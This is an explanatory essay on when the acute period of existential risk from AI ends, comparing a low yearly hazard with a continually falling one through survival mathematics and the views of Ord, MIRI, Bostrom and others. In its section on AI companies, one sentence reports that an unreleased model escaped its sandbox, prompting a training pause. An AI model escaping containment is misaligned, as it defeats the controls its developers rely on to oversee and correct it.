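# When Is Existential Risk from AI Over? Low Yearly Risk versus Continually Falling Risk

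## What it would mean for the acute AI risk period to end

The acute AI risk period is the time when AI poses a high risk of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many people who work on the subject expect this period to be temporary, and think that if humanity gets through it, people can then take their time deciding what to do next. On one view, the period ends once the chance of catastrophe in any given year is low. On a more demanding view, that chance must also keep falling towards zero, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain in the long run if it never shrinks.

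### The basic terms

The usual definition of existential catastrophe comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and is quoted in David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, a paper on the value of reducing such risks. The definition covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The second part includes outcomes that people survive, such as a collapse from which civilisation never recovers or a tyranny that never ends. Economic models tend to use a narrower definition. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) counts a catastrophe as existential if it kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to about zero. This keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out a future that is merely far worse than it could have been.

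Either way, a disaster has to be extremely severe to count as existential. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that a war killing everyone would be many times worse than a war killing 99% of people, because the remaining 1% could recover over centuries. By the same reasoning, an AI-assisted attack that killed a hundred million people would be among the worst events in history but not an existential catastrophe. So the acute risk period could end while AI continues to do a great deal of harm.

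The other terms come from the mathematics of survival. Suppose a wooden house has a 1% chance of burning down each year while it stands, and nobody will rebuild it. That 1% is the *hazard rate*, the chance of the event per year given survival so far. The *cumulative hazard* is the sum of the yearly rates, which is 0.3 after thirty years and 2 after two hundred. This sum can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. It overstates the chance of a fire because a house that burned in year 12 cannot burn again in year 40. The *total risk* is the probability of a fire at some point in the period, which is about 26% over thirty years and a little over 86% over two hundred.

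The *long-run survival probability* is the chance that the house never burns down. At a fixed hazard rate of 1% a year it is zero. It would also be zero at a fixed 0.01%, though the fire would take longer to happen on average. The owner could instead keep making the house safer, first by replacing the wiring, then by installing sprinklers, and so on, so that the hazard rate starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years. The first decade would then add 0.1 to the cumulative hazard, the second 0.05 and the third 0.025, and the total would never exceed 0.2. The house would have about an 82% chance of never burning down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply these quantities to humanity, and in their model too, long-run survival is possible only if the cumulative hazard is finite.

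### Where the idea of a passing danger comes from

The idea that humanity faces a dangerous period followed by safer times predates current worries about AI. A well-known version is in Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), where he wrote that we live during the hinge of history. He thought that humanity will survive its most dangerous and decisive period if people act wisely over the next few centuries. He was hopeful partly because later generations could spread beyond the Earth.

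The phrase "time of perils" comes from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), in which the astronomer Carl Sagan imagined the same history playing out on many planets. Life evolves, then intelligence, then technology, and the inhabitants discover that knowledge of nature's laws lets them both save and take lives on an unprecedented scale. Some civilisations agree on limits to what anyone may do and "safely pass through the time of perils", while others are less lucky or less prudent and perish.

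Thorstad turned the phrase into the hypothesis that humanity faces several centuries of high existential risk and, if it gets through them, low risk afterwards. The figures people usually quote support only the first half of this hypothesis, that risk is high. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* (2020) shaped much of this debate, put the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. The astronomer Martin Rees gave civilisation a 50% chance of collapsing by the same date, though a collapse is not necessarily an existential catastrophe, because people might recover from it. Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100.

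These are all guesses about how high the risk is now, and none addresses what happens to it afterwards. Sagan says that some civilisations survive, but not what yearly risk they then face. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who think there are good reasons to believe in a time of perils, remark that its proponents have defended it "surprisingly little, for its importance". Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is poorly supported.

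### The "acute risk period" in writing on AI

An early use of the phrase is in a December 2017 fundraising post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the safety of smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2017) worked backwards from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely have come just before.

On this account, reaching a good long-run future requires people to work out what such a future looks like, and nobody can do that well in a hurry. They therefore need a "stable period" in which to build up knowledge and judgement. They might also use that time to solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) for fully autonomous systems. The stable period cannot begin until the acute risk period ends, which means that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as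 well as people can, no longer threatens a catastrophe within a few decades. MIRI expected that irreversible decisions about the future made under that kind of time pressure would turn out catastrophically bad.

MIRI thought a "risk-mitigating technology" would end the acute risk period. The most likely way to get one soon enough, it thought, was to have early AGI systems carry out a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. Those systems should have only the capabilities the job requires, because every further capability makes alignment harder. The project building them would need a big enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety, and its developers would need to understand how their system solved problems internally.

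The technology step is meant to address proliferation. Even if one careful group builds a safe AGI, a careless group could build a dangerous one a few months later unless somebody prevents it. MIRI did not name the technology. Some readers took the list for MIRI's plan of action, but a follow-up note, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, explained that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see in a world where things had gone well. When a reader asked for the promised details, a reply beneath the note said that some of the topics were "reasonably sensitive" and that MIRI had gone back and forth over how to discuss them. So when the phrase came into use, the purpose of ending the period was to relieve time pressure, but there was no yearly probability at which the period would count as over.

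Six years later, MIRI (2024) was much more pessimistic about technical solutions arriving in time. It now put policy first and sought an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The halt would last until humanity's understanding had drastically changed and people could keep such systems away from malicious or incautious actors. MIRI also thought it was more possible than before for humanity to take on a "megaproject squarely aimed at ending the acute risk period".

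Someone has to decide when a halt like that can end. MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that regulators might have a hard time telling when it had become safe to move forward. Soares suggested that researchers could largely avoid this problem if they stopped trying to build AGI from scratch and worked instead on emulating whole human brains or enhancing human cognition, where he expected lower risks and much clearer criteria for success. That would make the regulators' job easier, but they would still have to decide what level of remaining risk to accept, and for how long.

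The companies that build the most capable systems now use similar language about themselves. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called the arrival of powerful AI a "rite of passage". The essay opens with a scene from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact* in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that Anthropic's rival OpenAI had paused frontier training in August, after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox (a sealed-off test environment).

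### Two standards for the end

Under the *safe-state standard*, the acute risk period ends once the hazard rate has dropped to a stated low level, regardless of whether the rate is now rising or falling. Anyone who uses this standard has to name the level and the unit of time, such as 0.1% a year or one in a million a year, and then show that the true rate is no higher. Engineers judge dams and reactors similarly, against a tolerable yearly chance of failure. Part of the standard's appeal is that the claim concerns present conditions, which people can at least try to check. Its weakness is that someone keen to declare the danger over can choose too high a level.

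Under the *declining-hazard standard*, the period ends only when the hazard rate is on course to keep falling fast enough that total risk, however far ahead one looks, stays below some ceiling short of certainty. A careful user will name the ceiling, because a total future risk of 60% could also meet this condition. The rate may rise occasionally, provided that the cumulative hazard still converges to a finite sum. A rate that levels off above zero fails the test, and so does one that falls forever but too slowly. (Ord's term "existential security", for a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low, expresses a closely related aim.) The declining-hazard standard is much harder to apply because nobody can measure a decline over future centuries, so the case for one has to rest on some mechanism that will keep pushing the rate down.

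Yearly risk can be low without continuing to fall. For example, a world might get through the arrival of advanced AI and have its hazard rate settle at 0.1% a year. Someone who had set the threshold at 0.1% would declare the acute risk period over. That threshold is lenient, because it is about half the yearly risk implied by Ord's estimate of one in six by 2100, which he compared to Russian roulette. Spread evenly over the eighty years after his book came out, his estimate works out at a little over 0.2% a year from all causes.

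The same world never meets the declining-hazard standard, because its yearly risk stays constant. Its total risk is about 9.5% over the first century, 63% over a thousand years and more than 99.99% over ten thousand, and its probability of surviving indefinitely is zero. A stricter threshold for yearly risk only delays this outcome. At a constant one in a million a year, total risk is only about 1% over ten thousand years, but 63% over a million.

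Someone could still accept the lenient verdict without making an arithmetic mistake, if they thought the low rate only had to hold for a while. MIRI's stable period is supposed to give people time to find something better. At a steady 0.1% a year, the total risk is about 5% if that takes fifty years and more than 99% if it takes five thousand.

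## How yearly risk adds up over long periods

To survive a century, humanity has to survive each of its hundred years, so the chance of getting through the century is the product of the hundred yearly survival chances. Let r₁ be the chance of existential catastrophe in the first year, r₂ the chance in the second year given survival through the first, and so on. The chance of surviving n years is then

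S(n) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ).

Each r is the chance of catastrophe in a given year if humanity has survived until then, so the formula does not assume that the risk in one year is independent of the risk in the next. The worked examples below are illustrations, not published forecasts, unless they are attributed to someone.

### A constant yearly risk

If the yearly risk never changes, the formula simplifies to (1 − r)ⁿ. For the world that settled at 0.1% a year, this gives a survival chance of 90.5% after 100 years, 36.8% after 1,000 and about 0.005% after 10,000. Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change used 0.1% as the yearly chance of extinction, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner set the present-day risk in their simulation to match it. If humanity had faced that risk every year since farming began roughly 10,000 years ago, the odds against anyone being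 here now would have been about 22,000 to one.

In *The Precipice*, Ord considers a rate ten times lower, a constant 1% per century. Humanity would then last another 100 centuries on average, which he says is only 5% of the time it has already survived. This average is somewhat higher than the typical outcome because a few very long-lived futures pull it up. The cumulative chance of catastrophe passes one half in the 69th century, and humanity has only a 37% chance of surviving all 100 centuries.

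Over longer periods, almost any constant rate is fatal. In Reflective Altruism's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a blog post, Thorstad writes the risk over N periods as 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ and applies it to a billion years, which is ten million centuries. For an even chance of lasting that long at a constant rate, the risk per century would have to be about 7 in 100 million. Making a single century safer does very little for that total if the other 9,999,999 stay as dangerous as before. Among the errors that Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, finds in estimates of the value of reducing risk is a focus on cumulative risk where the risk per period is what matters. (By "cumulative risk" he means the total risk, whereas Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same phrase for the cumulative hazard.)

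Small yearly risks also add up in models that include a time of perils. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerns a model in which risk jumps during the perils and then settles at a floor of 1 in 10,000 per period. The commenter calculated that if a period is a year, humanity's chance of surviving a million years beyond the perils is about 10⁻⁴³. The commenter objected that this amounts to assuming that a long-lived, technologically advanced civilisation is impossible.

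### From yearly chances to a continuous rate

Nothing about the danger depends on dividing time into years, and the mathematics gets easier without the division. Let h(t) be the hazard rate at time t, and S(t) the chance of surviving until then. Over a very short interval dt, the chance of a catastrophe is h(t) dt for a world that is still there, so S falls by h(t) × S(t) × dt. Dividing by S shows that the natural logarithm of S falls at exactly the rate h. Survival is certain at the start, so S(0) = 1, and adding up the falls from time 0 to time t gives

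S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The integral is the cumulative hazard, which this formula converts into a survival probability. A cumulative hazard of 0.1 leaves a 90.5% chance of survival, 1 leaves 36.8%, and 10 leaves about 0.005%. The timing of the danger doesn't affect the result, so ten years at 1% a year lower the chance of survival as much as a hundred years at 0.1%.

A yearly chance r differs slightly from a continuous rate because risk compounds within the year. The exact conversion, given in Stanford's course notes *Survival analysis*, replaces each r with −ln(1 − r) before adding. The difference is negligible for a chance of 0.1%, which becomes 0.10005%, but noticeable for a chance of one in six, which becomes 0.182 instead of 0.167.

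### When indefinite survival is possible

The long-run survival probability, S∞, is the value that S(t) approaches as t grows without limit. It is above zero exactly when the cumulative hazard over all time is finite.

A hazard rate is never negative, so the cumulative hazard can only stay level or rise. It therefore either approaches a finite limit M or grows without bound. If it approaches M, then S∞ = exp(−M), which is positive but may be small. For example, an M of 5 leaves a survival chance of 0.7%. If the cumulative hazard grows without bound, the survival chance falls below 1% when the hazard passes 4.6, below one in a million when it passes 13.8, and eventually below any positive number, so S∞ is zero.

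The yearly product gives the same result without calculus. Suppose the yearly risks have a finite sum and no year is certain to be fatal. Then after some year, the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so humanity has at least an even chance of surviving everything after that year. Each of the finitely many years up to that point also leaves some chance of survival, so the product of all these chances is positive. Conversely, suppose the sum of the yearly risks grows without limit. Since 1 − r is never greater than exp(−r), S(n) is at most exp(−(r₁ + … + rₙ)). This bound falls to zero, so S(n) does too.

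Eubanks (2008), in *Survival Strategies*, applied this argument to anything that can be permanently lost, from the data on a hard drive to a civilisation. He called a sequence of yearly survival chances "survivable" if its infinite product is above zero. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, used the same condition for an entity that keeps copies of itself.

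Doctors and engineers normally assume that the total hazard, added up over time, grows without limit. In the Stanford notes, a hazard function must be non-negative and "integrate to ∞ eventually". This is reasonable for patients and machine parts, since every patient eventually dies and every part eventually fails. To meet the declining-hazard standard, we need grounds to think that humanity's case is different.

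A single constant danger is also enough to rule out any chance of surviving forever. Hazards from separate sources add together, so if one of them never shrinks, their sum over all time is infinite, even if all the others fall quickly. Asteroids and supervolcanoes may pose such a danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the natural hazard is below 1 in 870,000 a year. If it were exactly that high every year, humanity would have about a 32% chance of surviving natural hazards for a million years, and no chance of surviving them forever. They leave natural risk out of S∞, which in their model is the chance of never suffering a human-caused catastrophe. Ord similarly speaks of surviving until some external limit, such as the death of the last stars.

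### Ord's falling risk

In his second example, Ord again starts at 1% per century but cuts the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, then 0.81%, and so on. These risks add up to 10%, and multiplying the survival chances gives about a 90.46% chance of surviving every century. Ord draws from this the idea of a risk budget for the whole future.

For many centuries, the chance of survival is similar whether the risk falls or stays constant. After ten centuries, it is 93.7% if the risk falls and 90.4% if the risk stays at 1% per century. After a hundred centuries, the difference is much larger, with a 90.5% chance of survival if the risk falls and 36.6% if it stays constant.

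Eubanks measures the risk over an infinite future by asking how many years at the starting level of risk would be equally dangerous. He calls the answer the "years at risk". If each period's risk is a fraction b of the previous period's, the answer is 1/(1 − b) periods. In Ord's example b is 0.9, so the whole future is about as dangerous as ten centuries at 1%. If each century's risk were instead 99% of the previous century's, the future would be as dangerous as a hundred centuries at 1%. Humanity would then have only about a 37% chance of surviving forever, even though the risk still adds up to a finite total.

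### A fall can be too slow

A hazard rate can fall all the way towards zero and still add up to infinity. Suppose it starts at 0.1% a year and follows

h(t) = 0.001 / (1 + t/100),

with t in years. The rate halves by year 100, halves again by year 300, and is about one in ten million after a million years. The cumulative hazard is 0.1 × ln(1 + t/100), and a logarithm has no upper limit. Survival is about 79% after a thousand years and 40% after a million, on its way to zero.

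This is because each halving of the rate takes twice as long as the one before. The first hundred years add about 0.07 to the cumulative hazard. The next two hundred also add about 0.07, because the average yearly risk is half as high but there are twice as many years. The next four hundred add the same amount, as does every later period twice as long as the one before it.

Squaring the denominator, so that h(t) = 0.001 / (1 + t/100)², keeps the cumulative hazard below 0.1 over any period. The first hundred years add 0.05, the next two hundred add 0.025, and the next four hundred add 0.0125. The chance of surviving forever is about 90.5%.

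Trammell and Aschenbrenner, and also Sandberg and Armstrong, show that a hazard proportional to 1/t raised to some power has a finite sum only if the power is greater than 1. One version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's economic model produces a hazard that falls exactly as 1/t.

A finite cumulative hazard may not offer much protection, though. If the denominator above is raised to the power 1.1, the cumulative hazard approaches 1 and long-run survival is 36.8%. At a power of 1.01, it approaches 10 and long-run survival is about 0.005%. After a million years, survival on that last path is 41%, almost the same as the 40% on the 1/t path, whose cumulative hazard grows without limit. Even the 1/t path takes about a trillion years to bring survival down to 10%. Someone who cares about the next million years therefore does not learn much from hearing that the sum is finite, and needs to know how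 large it is.

### Temporary rises

Long-run survival depends only on the cumulative hazard, so the hazard rate does not have to fall every year. If a ten-year crisis raises the yearly risk by one percentage point on the path that leads to 90.5% survival, it adds 0.1 to the cumulative hazard and lowers long-run survival to 81.9%, whether it comes in the first century or the fiftieth. People would have good reason to avoid such a crisis, but it would not make eventual catastrophe certain.

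Recurring crises are more of a problem. If a crisis with a 1% chance of wiping out humanity comes every century forever, the risks add up without limit. Making the crises rarer may not be enough. Suppose they come in years 100, 200, 400, 800 and so on. Humanity would have an 87% chance of surviving the fourteen crises in the first million years. But because the crises never end and each is as deadly as the first, the chance of surviving them all still falls toward zero. If they instead came every century but each was half as deadly as the one before, their risks would add up to only 2%.

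Crises could also become shorter. Suppose a danger returns every century and carries a risk of 1% a year while it lasts. The first crisis lasts a year, the second six months, the third three months, and each later one half as long as the one before. The hazard rate never settles at zero because it returns to 1% in every crisis, but the total added risk is again 2%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for such cases when they say that survival requires, "roughly", a world on track to grow ever safer.

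### Low and flat against high and falling

The two standards for ending the acute risk period can rank the same two worlds differently. In the first world, the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year. In the second, it starts at 0.5% a year and halves every twenty years. Initially, someone who looks only at the yearly rate will prefer the first world.

| Year | Flat world: yearly risk | Flat world: chance of surviving to this year | Falling world: yearly risk | Falling world: chance of surviving to this year |
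|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 98.0% | 0.25% | 93.0% |
| 46 | 0.1% | 95.5% | 0.1% | 89.1% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 90.5% | 0.016% | 87.0% |
| 143 | 0.1% | 86.7% | 0.004% | 86.7% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 81.9% | 0.0005% | 86.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 36.8% | practically zero | 86.6% |

The falling world has the lower yearly risk from about year 46. But because its early risk is higher, its overall chance of having survived remains below the flat world's until about year 143. A person who cares only about their children and grandchildren could reasonably choose the flat world.

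Almost all of the falling world's danger over 1,000 years comes in the first two centuries. Its chance of surviving to year 1,000 therefore barely depends on whether the yearly risk keeps halving after that, which would bring it down to an absurd few in a billion billion. If the halving stopped at year 200 and the yearly risk stayed at 0.0005%, survival to year 1,000 would be 86.2%, only slightly lower than if the halving continued. But survival to year one million would be under 1%, so continued decline matters a great deal over that longer period.

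At year 46 the hazard rate is 0.1% in both worlds. Even a perfect measurement of that rate could not distinguish them, and a safe-state standard set at 0.1% would give the same result for both. But from then on, the falling world has a 97% chance of never suffering a catastrophe, compared with zero for the flat world.

Sepulveda-Jimenez had the same difficulty estimating the chance that civilisation collapses beyond recovery within 1,000 years. He compared three kinds of model, including a time of perils model, and used forecasts of extinction by 2100 to inform them. The central estimates ranged from about 1% to about 49%, almost entirely because the models made different assumptions about how the yearly risk changes over time. This is to be expected, since forecasts that stop at 2100 provide little information about the following nine centuries.

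Someone who doesn't know whether they are in the flat or the falling world can still calculate their chance of surviving for ever by averaging the survival probabilities of the two worlds, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If they think at year 46 that the two are equally likely, the chance is half of 97% (falling) plus half of zero (flat), or a little under 49%. Averaging the hazard rates instead would wrongly give a long-run survival probability of zero, because the averaged rate levels off at 0.05% a year.

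## Choosing between low risk and continually falling risk

Whether yearly risk has to keep falling depends on how much total risk people will accept and over what period. A constant risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year is low enough for someone who would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over the next century. But for someone who wants humanity to last until the stars burn out, the yearly risk must either keep falling or be extremely low.

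### Ord's existential security

Ord treats existential security as the first stage of a strategy for humanity. Once people have reached it, they can take their time over what he calls the long reflection, working out what kind of future to aim for before trying to achieve it. MIRI's stable period has a similar purpose, though Ord is concerned with existential risk from every source.

Ord divides the first stage into preserving humanity's potential and protecting it. Preserving it means escaping immediate danger, through direct work on the most pressing risks and near-term changes to norms and institutions. Protecting it means building lasting safeguards. Ord compares the first task to fighting the latest fire and the second to making sure that fire never again poses a serious threat. He thinks it is enough for civilisation to reliably take new risks seriously when they appear, and then manage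 or avoid them, without having foreseen every danger.

A world could survive the arrival of AGI with its potential intact but have no protection against the next dangerous technology. Its yearly risk might be very low for a while, so someone who checked only that figure would miss the lack of protection.

Ord wants humanity to bring this century's risk down to a very low level and then keep reducing it, so that the total risk over the whole future stays small (as in his example with a 90% chance of lasting survival). He calls this total a strict *risk budget* and a "non-renewable resource". He considers zero risk an impossible target and warns that trying to reach it may well be counterproductive.

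Suppose the risk budget is 10% for all time. Ten centuries at 1% each would use up nearly all of it, and people in the next century could take almost no risk. If each century instead got a new budget of 1%, people could stay within the limit every century while the total risk approached 100%. This is a strong reason to set one budget for the whole future.

Ord suggests that keeping risk falling may be easier than it sounds. Better understanding of existential risk, or a more patient and prudent civilisation, would reduce the danger in many later centuries as well as the present one, so risk could keep falling even if effort to reduce it stayed constant. Humans may also have only a limited number of new dangers left to invent.

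The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Existential security* defines Ord's term differently, as "a stable state of negligible existential risk", which is closer to the safe-state standard. Ord's phrase "low and stays low" could describe either standard, but his budget and his numerical example both fit a falling rate better.

### States and trajectories

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, had already proposed that civilisation should aim for a sustainable trajectory rather than settle into a sustainable state as soon as it can. He explained the difference with a rocket. It can stay on its launch pad for a long time and drift in outer space for much longer, but in mid-air it will soon run out of fuel. Reducing the thrust until the rocket just hovered would keep it in place a little longer, but it would crash when the tank was empty. Its controllers would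 do better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity.

Bostrom thinks humanity is in mid-air. Unlike the rocket's controllers, though, nobody knows the best rate at which to burn the fuel.

The analogy gives two reasons not to rely on a low yearly risk alone. The low risk may depend on something that won't last, such as a few governments' willingness to keep enforcing a halt to AI development. And a path that is more dangerous at first may be safer overall, as the world with falling risk was compared with the one with flat risk.

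But Bostrom's rocket has also reached a state once it is in outer space, so his argument allows a good trajectory to end at a constant, very low level of risk. The argument is a reason not to judge safety by today's yearly risk alone, and it does not show that the risk must fall forever.

### When a flat rate is low enough

Michael Aird argued for such an ending in 2020, in a commentary on Ord's idea. Constant risk makes catastrophe certain only if the future has no end. Suppose instead that some external limit, such as the death of the last stars, will end humanity's prospects in a trillion years whatever anyone does. If people cut existential risk to 1 in 100 trillion a year and never reduced it further, the total risk over the trillion years would be only about 1%. Aird added that his reasoning might be flawed, but the arithmetic is right.

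He therefore described existential security as a state in which total existential risk across all time is low. Either a falling rate of risk or a constant rate that is low enough could produce this state.

The same calculation works for any budget and any horizon. Let B be the risk budget, T the number of years it has to cover and h a flat hazard rate. Total risk is 1 − exp(−hT), and keeping this at or below B requires

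h ≤ −ln(1 − B) / T ≈ B / T.

The highest acceptable flat rate is roughly the risk budget divided by the horizon. This approximation is accurate to within about half a percent for a 1% budget, but it is too strict for large budgets. For a 50% budget, the exact limit is about 39% higher than the approximation.

The table applies the rule to a 1% budget and compares each limit with 1 in 870,000 a year. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) gives that figure as the likely ceiling on natural extinction risk.

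| Horizon | Highest flat hazard rate for a 1% budget | Natural-risk ceiling compared with that limit |
|---|---|---|
| A century | 1 in 10,000 a year | 87 times lower |
| A millennium | 1 in 100,000 a year | about 9 times lower |
| A million years | 1 in 100 million a year | about 115 times higher |
| A trillion years | 1 in 100 trillion a year | about 115 million times higher |

The ceiling on natural risk comes from how long humanity has survived. Our genus, *Homo*, is about two million years old. At a constant extinction risk of 1 in 870,000 a year, it would have had only a 10% chance of lasting that long, and at higher rates the chance would have been even smaller. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also give a much more conservative bound of 1 in 14,000 a year, which relies only on the 200,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* has certainly existed. At that rate, the chance of surviving so long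 would have been roughly one in a million.

These bounds could be biased, because nobody would be here to calculate them if humanity had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this bias in several ways. In the simplest model, where the ability to make scientific observations arises by chance at a constant rate, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two. The bias becomes severe only if observers need a long and almost fixed time to appear, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider implausible. Their bounds exclude human-made dangers, including AI, because our ancestors' survival is no evidence about risks they never faced.

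Natural risk would therefore use up only a small part of a 1% budget over a century or a millennium, but it could be a serious problem over a million years. If the true rate were at the ceiling, natural hazards alone would use up the whole budget in about 8,700 years. The true rate may be far lower, because the ceiling is an upper bound rather than an estimate. If it is not far lower, people would have to reduce natural risks too, for example by deflecting asteroids.

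This also makes Aird's safe state look less like an alternative to falling risk. Humanity would have to reduce the rate by a factor of 100 billion to get from around 0.1% a year to 1 in 100 trillion. The two standards would differ only in what they required after that.

### Limits that people have proposed

Safety regulators commonly use flat yearly limits. In the British nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". The upper limit happens to match a 1% budget spread over a century. But a nuclear plant closes after some decades, whereas humanity's survival has no planned end, and people can learn from a plant accident but not from their own extinction.

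Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, makes some allowance for the difference between a meltdown and extinction. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he starts from an acceptable meltdown risk of one in ten million a year and argues that the acceptable risk of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion a year. At those rates, the total risk would take between one million and ten million years to reach 1%.

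*Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) sets a far stricter limit. It derives acceptable risks from three obligations to future generations, which are fairness, finishing humanity's unfinished business and keeping options open. All three risks are at or below 10⁻²⁰. If 10⁻²⁰ were a yearly risk, the total risk would take a billion billion years to reach 1%.

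Frontier AI companies have mostly avoided choosing a number of this kind. They tend to use capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger extra safeguards. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues for an explicit risk tolerance, meaning the aggregate level of risk that society will accept from AI, and says regulators should in principle set it through democratically legitimate processes. No developer had explicitly set one at the time. A company can use a capability threshold to decide when to add safeguards, but the threshold does not measure how much risk remains afterwards or how long people are prepared to bear it.

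### Whose future counts

The choice of horizon is largely ethical. If only people now alive matter, the horizon is roughly the rest of their lives. If that is forty years, a 1% budget allows a flat hazard rate of about 1 in 4,000 a year.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) found that this view can justify enormous one-off risks. He assumed that people have forty years left on average without superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), and that with it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately then increases expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an expected lifespan of about 42 years, slightly more than forty.

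The acceptable risk is lower if waiting makes the launch safer. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the launch risk. If that work removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about 19%, which takes a little over nine years from a starting risk of 50%. Waiting longer would lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths than the extra safety would save.

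These deaths are the strongest consideration in favour of the view. About 170,000 people die every day, and under a policy of waiting for very low risk, many of the old and ill would lose their only chance of a cure. But in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that this was the correct stance, and that it might be one component of a more plausible view. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Häggström read the paper as a case for accelerating AI and called that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he is one of the existing people whose interests the calculation covers.

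People who hope to benefit from the longer lifespans would also need a lower yearly risk, because they would be exposed to it for longer. For someone who expects to live for 1,400 years, a 1% lifetime risk budget allows only about 1 in 140,000 a year, which is 35 times stricter than the limit for someone with forty years left. A successful launch would therefore give even entirely self-interested people a reason to want much lower risk afterwards.

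A discount rate gives a softer horizon, because later years count for less and less but never reach zero weight. Suppose each year of human life is equally good, the discount rate is ρ and the hazard rate is h. The value of the future is proportional to 1/(ρ + h), compared with 1/ρ if there were no hazard, so the share of value lost is h/(ρ + h). To keep the loss to 1% or less, h must be at most ρ/99.

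At Stern's rate of 0.1% a year, that comes to about 1 in 99,000, close to the limit for a horizon of a thousand years. Higher rates allow much more risk. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that macroeconomic models typically use about 5% a year, which would allow a hazard rate of 1 in 2,000. The average in experiments on individuals is about 33%, which would allow 1 in 300.

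Stern rejected the idea that people's welfare matters less simply because they live later. He discounted the future only because those people might never exist. His 0.1% rate therefore already assumes a level of extinction risk, which makes it a poor guide to how much extinction risk to accept. If people made the world safer, the discount rate should fall, and the limit on any additional risk would become stricter.

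Growiec and Prettner show that this can weaken the motive to act. In their model, a planner who cares equally about every generation, in a population of constant size, discounts the future at a rate equal to the extinction risk. The higher the planner thinks this risk is, the less worthwhile it seems to invest in the future, including in preventing extinction.

At a constant yearly hazard rate h, humanity lasts 1/h years on average. Cutting the rate from 0.1% to 0.05% therefore adds a thousand years to the expected future, while the same cut of 0.05 percentage points from 1% adds only about five. High risk weakens the case for small improvements, but a lasting drop from 1% to one in a million would still add nearly a million years. Growiec and Prettner allow for this when they make an exception for interventions that people believe will succeed in lowering the risk.

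Treating Stern's figure as certain also undervalues the long-term future. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year and a 1% chance that it settles at one in a million a year. Humanity's expected future is then about 11,000 years, and about 10,000 of those come from the 1% chance of the lower rate.

Ethics affects how much risk people accept, as well as how far into the future they count it. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), an earlier paper by Growiec and Prettner, AI-driven growth raises both consumption and the extinction hazard, which levels off at some maximum. A benevolent planner accepts only a rather small long-run risk if additional consumption quickly loses its value to people, but a much larger one if it loses value slowly.

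Someone who cares equally about all future people must consider risk over however long humanity could last. Over that period, as Bostrom argued in 2013, even a relatively small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value on many theories of value. This view naturally supports the declining-hazard standard. Someone who holds it could accept Aird's flat rate if it were achievable, but could not accept 1 in 10,000 a year permanently, because almost everyone they care about would live after the budget ran out.

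### When emergency measures should end

A very strict standard could be unusable. Suppose governments halt the development of more advanced AI and agree not to resume it until risk is on course to fall for thousands of years. Perhaps nobody will ever be able to show that, so a measure meant for an emergency could become permanent.

Bostrom's 2026 paper warns that, among other ways an AI pause could go wrong, a brief moratorium might turn into a "de facto permaban". He describes two ways this could happen without anyone intending it. People might keep putting off the end of the pause, like a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Or the decision might always rest with people who are neither very old nor very ill, and who would personally gain from waiting a few more decades. By then, a new group with the same reasons for delay would be in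 charge.

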